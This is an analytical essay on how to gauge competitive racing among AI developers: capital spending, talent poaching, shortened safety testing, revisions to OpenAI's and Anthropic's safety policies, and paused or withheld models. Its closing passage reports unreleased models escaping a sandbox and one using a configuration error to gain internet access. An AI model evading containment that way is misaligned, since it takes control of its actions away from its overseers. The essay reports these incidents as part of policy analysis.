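In the previous section's example, some ordinary firms built a data center because investors rewarded companies that seemed to be racing. In late 2026, investors gave companies little such encouragement. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one large data-center operator to announce a cut within six months.

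A change in share price after an earnings report may not be a reaction to capital spending, because the company publishes its other results at the same time. Alphabet reported record capital spending alongside lower profit than analysts expected and slower advertising growth. Amazon's results also fell short of expectations, and its forecast for the holiday season was cautious. Meta beat expectations, and its shares rose even though it had raised the bottom of its spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion, as ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports.

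In April, Alphabet and Meta each added $10 billion to their budgets on the same afternoon. Alphabet's shares rose 6.6% in late trading, and Meta's fell by more than 6%. Alphabet could show rapid growth in its cloud business, while Meta has no cloud business. Investors seem to have objected to spending without visible revenue more than to spending itself.

Alphabet kept spending after investors turned against it. In July it raised its guidance again, by $15 billion, and reported negative free cash flow. Its shares fell 7% the next day, and *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) gives the negative cash flow as one reason. In the following quarter Alphabet's capex rose from $44.9 billion to $51.4 billion, and the company said spending would increase significantly in 2027.

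Alphabet kept spending after its shares fell, which makes it unlikely that it spends to impress shareholders. This is weaker evidence about whether the company is sure of its customers or afraid of falling behind, since either could lead it to ignore a bad week in the market. Much of the autumn's spending must also have been under contract before the shares fell. The plan for 2027 is more informative because Alphabet announced it after seeing the market's reaction, but so far it is only guidance.

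Microsoft's shares rose after it spent less than it had forecast. The German analysis credits the company with more disciplined investment. Microsoft attributed the difference to a late delivery, so shareholders may have rewarded restraint the company did not choose.

Managers also differ in how much they need to care what shareholders think. Meta is creating a class of non-voting shares, partly so that it can raise money while Zuckerberg stays in control. The company justifies this by the scale of investment "required to compete". That may be true, but the argument also suits a founder who wants to raise capital without diluting his voting power.

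### Separating rivalry from demand

An economist could compare each company's changes in guidance with the growth of its own orders and with what its rivals announced in the previous quarter. If spending followed rivals' announcements more closely than the company's own orders, that would be evidence of deterrence or herding. Same-day announcements can't be used for this test. In April all four companies published within two minutes of each other, so neither Alphabet nor Meta can have raised its budget in response to the other's new figure.

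Rivalry is hard to distinguish from demand as a cause of spending, mainly because a better AI model increases demand for every cloud company at once. Their budgets would then rise together even if each company ignored the others. Separating the two causes would require a case in which one company's spending changed for a reason unrelated to demand, and Microsoft's late deliveries come close. If Amazon and Alphabet had trimmed their plans after hearing that Microsoft was behind schedule, it would suggest that they had been spending to compete with Microsoft. Both instead expect to spend more in 2027, but this is only mild evidence for demand, since Microsoft had also said that its plan was unchanged.

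The explanations also imply different things about a downturn. A company that builds for customers should cut back when its own orders fall, while companies that follow one another would cut back only when a prominent one does. If suppliers' money is sustaining construction, projects should stall once the guarantees end, regardless of demand. The cut that fund managers expect from one of the large operators would therefore be useful evidence, especially if that company's orders were weak and everyone else's were strong.

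### Why spending reveals little about safety

A company that expected AI to remain a minor business would almost never promise suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, or let its free cash flow turn negative to install chips. The spending is therefore very strong evidence that these companies are committed to AI. It is probably almost no evidence of whether they give up safety because of a rival, since a developer that keeps all its safety tests would want nearly as much computing as one that cuts them.

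The company doing the spending is also often different from the one making decisions about safety. Amazon's accounts show the cost of data centers that Anthropic uses, but Anthropic decides how long to test its models. OpenAI leases most of its computing, so much of the spending on its computing appears in other companies' capex. Ranking developers by their own capex would put OpenAI far below companies with less advanced models.

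How a developer uses its computing would be better evidence of race intensity than its capital spending. In July Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google was devoting a significant part of its computing to its next model, Gemini 4, while it was still testing the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. If a developer moved computing from safety tests to training because a rival had launched a model, that would be direct evidence of race intensity, but it would not change the developer's capital spending.

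Spending on this scale could still reduce safety later. A developer with long leases has to pay rent whether or not its next model is ready, which gives it a reason to release early. OpenAI is more exposed to that pressure than Alphabet, which held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Tests skipped under this pressure would count towards race intensity only if the developer had signed the leases to keep up with a competitor.

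## Hiring, pay and the movement of staff

A developer that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips also needs people who know how to train a model on them. 이's Korean newspaper article *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* quotes a recruiter who thinks only 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, have built and deployed a large foundation model. Recruiters gain when employers believe talent is scarce, but AI developers clearly compete for the same people.

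Hiring is a mixed indicator because paying staff is a real cost, while advertising a job costs very little. Epoch AI, a research organization, points out that one listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD monitor, reported that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists. An observer who counts all 32 as new staff may be including positions that are never filled. Reports of pay offers are even harder to interpret because they often come from the rival that stands to lose the employee.

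### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began contacting researchers himself to staff a new superintelligence group. According to 이, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI on June 12 for a 49% stake, and Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with some of his staff to lead the group. Later that month Meta hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, and several other OpenAI researchers. Meta Superintelligence Labs opened on June 30. In July Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation-model team, left for Meta. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Bloomberg reported that his package was worth $200 million over several years.

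The best-known figure came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in mid-June that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay (Desmarais, 2025). Daily Sabah's *Meta offered $100M bonuses to recruit OpenAI employees* quotes him as saying that Meta had approached "a lot of people on our team" and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far.

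Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told a staff meeting that Altman was "just being dishonest" in suggesting that everyone got such offers. He also accused Altman of making counteroffers to keep people, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. But Bosworth said Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation, though not as a signing bonus. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai each denied receiving a $100 million bonus, according to Republic World (2025).

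Altman's claim that Meta had offered researchers $100 million was cheap talk. An offer that large would be a costly signal of how badly Meta wanted a researcher, but Altman could describe one without spending anything, and outsiders could not check private offers. The claim made OpenAI look like the leader and flattered the employees who had stayed. It may also have worked against him by giving those employees a reason to ask for a raise.

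Bosworth had his own reason to play down the figure, because he was speaking to Meta employees who had not received such offers. His admission that a few people had been worth that much to Meta went against this interest, so it is probably the most credible statement in the exchange. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were talking day and night with people who had offers from Meta, and that OpenAI was adjusting its pay. This supports Bosworth's admission, since OpenAI would be unlikely to respond this way unless the offers were real, but it doesn't show how large they were.

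Even a confirmed offer is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher would save any developer 30 by preventing a failed training run, and a developer that wants to weaken its rival would gain another 20 by hiring the researcher away from it. An ordinary developer would pay up to 30, and one that wants to weaken its rival would pay up to 50. An offer of 40 could therefore come only from the second kind of developer, but an offer of 25 could come from either. Outsiders may learn the offer but not how much the researcher would save the developer, which could be a very large amount. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article on AI pay, reports that one full experiment on a base model can cost more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

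### Acquisitions, retention grants and non-competes

Developers also buy start-ups to get their engineers. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* cites OpenAI's purchase of Openclaw, and quotes an executive who says roles he could once fill in two or three months now take four to six months or more. A company that buys a team instead of recruiting one is probably in a hurry. But the price rarely shows what the people alone were worth. Meta's $14.3 billion, for example, also bought nearly half of a working business.

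Retention grants are shares that employees receive only if they stay for a certain time. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. That suggests OpenAI was very worried about losing people, though some might have left to start a company rather than join a competitor.

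Employees' eventual wealth can overstate what a developer chose to pay them. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Their options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and Anthropic set its IPO price at $83, so much of their wealth comes from the share price rising after the grants. Employees could already exercise options accounting for $73 billion of the gains, so only the other $46 billion gave them a reason to stay.

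IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports another $23.7 billion of restricted stock that Anthropic had yet to record as an expense and would recognize over an average of about 2.1 years. This figure is a better guide to the company's current efforts to keep staff. OODA Loop reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei said he would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Anthropic's fast-rising share price may also have made matching them unnecessary.

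A non-compete clause stops a departing employee from joining a rival for some period. An employer that pays a researcher to stay idle gets no work in return and benefits mainly because rivals learn less. A paid non-compete is therefore more direct evidence of rivalry than a salary, and a longer one suggests the employer expects its secrets to stay valuable longer. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies were using strict non-competes to keep elite researchers. California law voids most non-competes, however, so one can infer little from their absence in a San Francisco contract.

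To keep knowledge from competitors, Google DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The embargo may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers who want to publish, which would be a real disadvantage. Staff also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products. That restriction comes closer to a loss of safety, though a company with no rivals might dislike such papers too.

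### Moves between laboratories

The best data on staff moves in 2026 come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the table, DeepMind's ratio is for the third quarter of 2026 and the others are for 2025. The last column shows what the ratio would be if 10% of each company's staff left every year.

| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly staff growth since 2022 | Hires per departure if 10% left |
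|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | 27% | 3.7 |
| Meta | 3 | not reported | not known |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 10.7 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 16.2 |

A company that grows by 152% while losing 10% of its staff has to hire 162% of its original headcount, or 16.2 people for each one who leaves. Much of Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in this ratio could therefore come from growth, even if its employees were no more loyal. Where people go is more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the past twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Staff told Nolan that they left because of cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

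*Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed model team in a year, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. It puts top yearly pay at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), whereas 华尔街见闻 reports packages above 100 million yuan for a handful of people. Both articles rely partly on recruiters. One recruiter told ChinaTechNews' source that only about a dozen Chinese companies can keep spending heavily on training foundation models. Pay for the best people can therefore rise while the number of competitors falls.

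Staff moves can also make a race more dangerous, whatever the employers intend. Researchers take with them knowledge of data mixtures, training methods and failed experiments, which 华尔街见闻 calls the recipe, and some reveal parts of it in job interviews. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose advantage shrank in this way could respond by taking fewer precautions.

### Safety staff and everyone else

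Total headcount is a poor measure even of the size of an AI effort. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm, finds that hiring at twelve large technology companies is 25% below its 2019 level. The twelve include Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, whose capital spending has soared. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. But Epoch AI found that the share of Anthropic's job listings in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% in a year, and OpenAI's rose from 18% to 28%. Companies with more customers need more salespeople, whether or not they are racing.

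Staff composition is better evidence of race intensity, because it shows what a developer gives up when people are scarce. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff. According to a summary by Mentat, she found about 373 at four developers, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

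Safety staff's share of the whole workforce can be misleading, however. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, 500 people who make models more capable and 400 others. It then grows to 150 safety staff, 750 capability staff and 2,100 others. Safety staff fall from 10% of the workforce to 5%, although there are still five capability staff for each of them. The ratio of safety to capability staff is therefore a better measure. A change in that ratio after a rival's launch is better evidence of competitive pressure than its level, since a developer without rivals might also neglect safety.

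Outsiders can rarely calculate even that ratio. Zeki's data include "members of technical staff", a title that could cover both someone who trains a model and someone who tests it. Definitions of safety work also differ. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with 373 at four companies unless the two counts use different definitions or the field grew quickly.

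*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at publications instead. A commenter on the post objected that developers rarely publish research that would improve frontier models, so their published work can make them look more devoted to safety than they are.

AI also does part of the work now. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that, according to the prospectus, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but if a developer can expand its capability work without hiring anyone, a steady staffing ratio could hide a large shift in effort.

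### Reassignments and departures

Staff reassignments can reveal priorities that don't show up in headcount. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in early April 2026 and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

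Anthropic gave up features it could have sold, so the reassignment was costly. It began months before the company disclosed its security incidents in July, so it was not a response to the bad publicity. But a racing developer might also have moved the 150 engineers, because better security protects a lead from theft, and reliability and privacy please customers. The researchers' move is stronger evidence against racing, since a racing developer would especially want to keep them on training. However, Anthropic does not say how many researchers moved, and it published its account while under pressure to show that it took safety seriously.

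Departures are even harder to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that safety staff were leaving OpenAI because the company was increasingly marginalizing people focused on AGI safety. If he was right, the departures were a sign that the company's priorities had changed, but he did not show that a rival had caused the change.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The State of AI reports that he left the industry and that Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. Coxon gave up a well-paid career, so he probably believed what he said. The lead still worked for Anthropic and had something to lose by agreeing. Both knew far more about Anthropic than outsiders do, but their sincerity doesn't prove that the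 company dropped a particular precaution because of a rival.

People also leave for personal reasons, and may have several reasons at once. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) recounts that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, announced in July that she was leaving because of exhaustion. Two days later, reports said she had joined OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement. She may well have been exhausted and also have preferred the new job, so an observer would be guessing if they counted her departure as a protest or simple poaching.

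### What would separate a racing firm from a busy one

A developer that is meeting demand should hire as its orders grow, mostly in sales, support and reliability. The clearest sign of a racing developer would be that it moves people from safety testing to training or product work soon after a rival's launch, without replacing them, when its own orders have not changed. OpenAI's "code red" would not qualify, because it reportedly paused work on products.

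Suppose 30% of racing developers would make such a transfer after a rival's launch, compared with 3% of others. The likelihood ratio is 10, so seeing the transfer would raise the probability that a developer is racing from 25% to 77%. If 80% of racing developers and 70% of others doubled their staff in a boom, seeing a developer do so would raise the probability only from 25% to 28%.

Outsiders would probably miss the transfer, because an engineer can change teams without changing title. Employees would notice it. An outside evaluator working inside the company might also notice if they could compare team lists from before and after the launch.

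## Shorter safety testing and weaker safety commitments

A developer that shortens its safety tests to launch before a competitor is giving up safety because of a rival, which is what race intensity means here. Capital spending and hiring are only indirect evidence of it. Building a data center costs money, but shortening tests saves money and time, so the reasoning about costly signals does not apply. The developer would also rather hide the change, since customers and regulators might object. Shortened testing is therefore an index, meaning evidence that was not produced to persuade anyone.

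Outsiders rarely see the test schedule. They hear about it from employees, or infer it from late safety documents and changes in written policy. The employees and the people who write these documents and policies all have an audience in mind. An observer also has to establish both that the developer gave up some safety and that a rival was the reason.

### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers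 were now given less than a week.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had only days to examine o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had promised to check whether people could misuse its models, for instance to make biological weapons, by training a model further on the dangerous task and measuring how well it then did, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions that it went on developing, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

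OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI did not dispute the length of the shortened schedule.

The testers are a reliable source on how many days they had, but a less reliable one on why executives chose the launch date. They are also the only source for the claim that executives chose it because of rivals.

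Leaks are also a biased sample, because people who are satisfied with their deadlines have little reason to contact a reporter. If 4% of testers at any company felt rushed enough to talk to one, a company with 200 testers would produce eight sources even if its testing was adequate. Reporters also have more contacts at some companies than at others, so the lack of a similar story about xAI in April 2025 is little evidence that xAI tested for longer.

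The report still deserves much more weight than an executive's remark about a rival. Suppose 60% of racing developers and 20% of others would be the subject of such a story. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the probability that the developer is racing from 25% to 50%.

### Whether fewer days meant less safety

A six-month test is about 26 times as long as a one-week test, so automated tests would have to cover about 26 times as much per day to make up the difference. They might manage this for routine questions, since a computer can run thousands of prompts through a model overnight.

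Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out how it tests for severe risks. Every model it covers goes through automated tests. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for slower work, such as having human experts try to draw out dangerous behavior. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that its tests have to keep up because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This would be a reason to automate testing even if OpenAI had no competitors.

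But an automated test can find only the dangers that someone thought to write a test for. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities two months into their work, long after a one-week test would have ended. Automation probably explains part of the reduction in testing time, but it is a poor substitute for giving people time to find problems they did not expect.

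Another possible explanation is that new models often differ little from old ones. A developer that has already tested a model does not need six months to test a slightly improved version, and OpenAI's framework normally requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one the company has already judged to be below its danger thresholds. But this explanation fits o3 badly, because the same framework lists o3 among the frontier models that need testing and uses the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a "generational model improvement".

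OpenAI may also have aimed its tests better. The 2025 framework focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI says does not meet its definition of severe harm and now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse. That is a coherent reason to run fewer tests. However, persuasion was the risk on which GPT-4o had scored highest, and Samadi (2026) points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that it gave the model its overall risk rating of "medium".

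Testing less often can improve the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It had just finished one round three days late, and it reports that the delay gave its teams time to refine their methods and get better results. An observer who counted tests per year would have concluded that safety had declined, when it may have improved. But if three extra days noticeably improved Anthropic's evaluations, testers who have less than a week in total are probably missing something.

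Six months is not an obvious standard either. Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive testing within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable than its predecessors. A few days is still short compared with a month, but the gap is much smaller than in the comparison with GPT-4.

### Models released before their safety documents

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and remaining risks. Google calls its version a model card. Developers have several times released a model before publishing its card.

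| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | No system card at release | Not applicable |

A company can technically keep a promise to publish findings about its models by deciding which releases the promise covers. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day, when it announced its new framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", citing GPT-4o and deep research as past examples. Google had labeled the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

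A company may finish its safety tests on time but publish the results late, and a company without competitors could be just as slow to publish. The delay still removes a safeguard, because outsiders cannot point out a missing test until the public is already using the model.

The timing of GPT-4o's release is more suggestive. OpenAI presented it the day before Google's annual developer conference opened, and Windows Central cites a 2024 report that OpenAI had planned the launch party before the safety tests. If OpenAI chose the date because of Google's event and would not have moved it whatever the tests found, that would be strong evidence of an intense race. But OpenAI may have chosen the day simply for publicity, and it may have been willing to cancel the party.

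### OpenAI's rule for less careful rivals

Unlike test schedules, written safety policies show what a company says it would do if a rival were less careful. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It reasons that the rival would already have raised the risk to the world, which would limit how much OpenAI's own precautions could achieve.

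OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 1, with OpenAI at 0.8 and a careless rival at 0.3, OpenAI could go down to just above 0.3 if it met the other two conditions. If every developer followed the same rule, none could start the decline, because each could lower its safeguards only in response to a less careful rival and would have to stay above that rival's level. But a single developer without such a rule could lower its safeguards first and lead the others to lower theirs.

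OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes routine judgments about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework's requirement for public acknowledgment is part of the special clause, so a rival's carelessness might influence a routine approval without any announcement.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that if a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger protection against theft, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL-3 is a set of protections against theft and misuse.) Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of recommendations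 for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The policy's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost.

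Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the highest requirements. As an example, it cited the RAND Corporation's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Some of these reasons would apply even to a monopolist, which would face the same ambiguous tests and the same hackers. But a monopolist that could not secure its models could wait, so these difficulties better explain why Anthropic rewrote its requirements than why it dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pledge matches the definition of race intensity almost word for word.

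A company would probably rather blame competitors than admit that a promise had become hard to keep, and the timing of Anthropic's policy change allows for that explanation. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Reaching it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the commitment to make the case. Promises become harder to keep when they are about to apply, whether or not a company has rivals. Anthropic says openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

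How much safety Anthropic gave up is also disputed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any existing protection, and that they had never thought it likely to pause. The old pledge also had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

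Williams and Freund nevertheless worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pledge, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny. In Fearon's terms, the pledge had partly tied the company's hands. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

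Anthropic has since softened the wording a little. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause even when the policy does not require it, and in the July 2026 version it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This statement is close to cheap talk, because Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

### When the rule depends on a belief

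Both policies tie a company's precautions to what it believes about its rivals. OpenAI needs evidence before it relaxes its precautions, while Anthropic, for its most capable future models, needs evidence before its commitment to delay applies.

| What the company knows about its rivals | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has released a dangerous system with weak safeguards | May lower its own, on conditions | No commitment to delay |
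| It cannot tell | Keeps its safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Keeps its safeguards | Delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Keeps its safeguards | Delays if needed to match them |

The second row matters most, because companies keep their best models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. If it leads, it promises to delay, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This resembles the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can take as much precaution as its lead allows.

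Two careful developers could both follow Anthropic's rule, each a year ahead of everyone except the other. Each would delay if it had strong evidence that the other was careful too. But if each were only 70% sure, neither would have that evidence, so neither would have to delay. Under OpenAI's rule, with the same 70% confidence, both would keep their safeguards, because neither could confirm that the other had dropped its own.

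Under a rule like Anthropic's, talk of a race can also create one. A rival can easily boast that it will soon have a comparable model, and that may be enough to convince a leader that it no longer has a significant lead. A company that wants to go ahead for commercial reasons also has a motive to believe the boast. Anthropic would still have to keep its ASL-3 protections, which do not depend on rivals, so the rule affects only the additional precautions that more dangerous models would need.

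### Measuring lost safety directly

Most of the innocent explanations for shorter testing, such as automation and better-targeted tests, apply to every model a company releases. Pressure from a rival should shorten testing mainly after the rival launches something. An observer could therefore compare how long a company tested the models it released soon after a rival's launch with how long it tested its other models.

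A hypothetical developer plans six weeks of testing for each of four models. Testers get six and five weeks for the two models it launches in quiet periods, but only three and two weeks for the two it launches within a month of a rival's release. The average falls from 5.5 weeks to 2.5. Automation cannot easily explain this three-week gap, because it would have shortened all four tests. Four releases are too few to be sure, and the comparison is impossible once rivals launch something every month, because no quiet periods remain.

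The calculation requires information that a developer could publish without revealing trade secrets: how many days outside evaluators had access to the model, which planned tests the developer dropped and why, whether the tested version was the one released, and when the developer last changed the launch date. Access time is the easiest to check, because the evaluators know it too. The list of dropped tests is needed to detect cases where a developer keeps the full number of days but does less testing.

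Current disclosure is patchy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI's framework commits it to independent evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities only when it thinks deeper testing is warranted, and only "when available and feasible". A month-long evaluation is not feasible if the launch is a week away, so the wording offers the least protection when the company is rushing to launch.

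Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The better ones let readers follow the reasoning from test results to the release decision. Meta's report on its 2026 model Muse Spark, for instance, describes the risks before and after the company added safeguards. Weaker ones leave out the decision rule, the test conditions or the exact version tested. OpenAI does acknowledge in its o1 card that it tested a near-final model and that the released one might perform differently. A document could include everything Samadi asks for without showing how much time testers had.

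In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold for automated research required more subjective judgments than it would like. This makes testing time more important, since a subjective judgment is easier to rush than a fixed test.

Anthropic's new policy could produce the most direct evidence yet. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic might consider the industry's overall risk high and justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers already pose. In that case, the report must explain how Anthropic's models and protections compare with theirs and how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

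Such a report would be a company's own public record of the safety it gave up because of its rivals. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, such as when Anthropic has heavily redacted a report on a highly capable model. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment on the report. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less time than that to test a model.

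## Pauses, withheld models and pledges to slow down

If cutting a test short suggests that a developer is racing, holding back a finished model should suggest that it is not. CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals includes a case study of how companies released their language models. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, months after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month with a system card describing its risks. CSET found Anthropic's delay more convincing because the company had given up revenue by waiting, a loss CSET classed as an installment cost. It thought that researchers valued the system card, but that the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it as a sign of caution.

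Critics object that Anthropic's delay slowed nobody, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. Some people suspect that OpenAI did so partly because its staff had heard how good Claude was, though one person who proposed this put the chance at only about 30%. Even if the delay had no effect on OpenAI, it could still be evidence that Anthropic was willing to wait. A better reason for doubt is that Anthropic was a young company and may not have been ready to serve millions of users, in which case it gave up less by waiting than CSET assumed.

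Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to her that the brief criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. She defended it as academic work. He told colleagues that such criticism from a director was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner was among the directors who removed Altman that month, and she left the board after he returned. The dispute suggests that developers care how outsiders rate their caution, so even a developer that is racing has a reason to display caution.

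### Five acts of restraint in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced to release broadly. It gave selected technology partners access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defenses before less careful developers had similar models.

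OpenAI paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause, which followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Anthropic wrote in its August post on alignment and security that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks that models train on.

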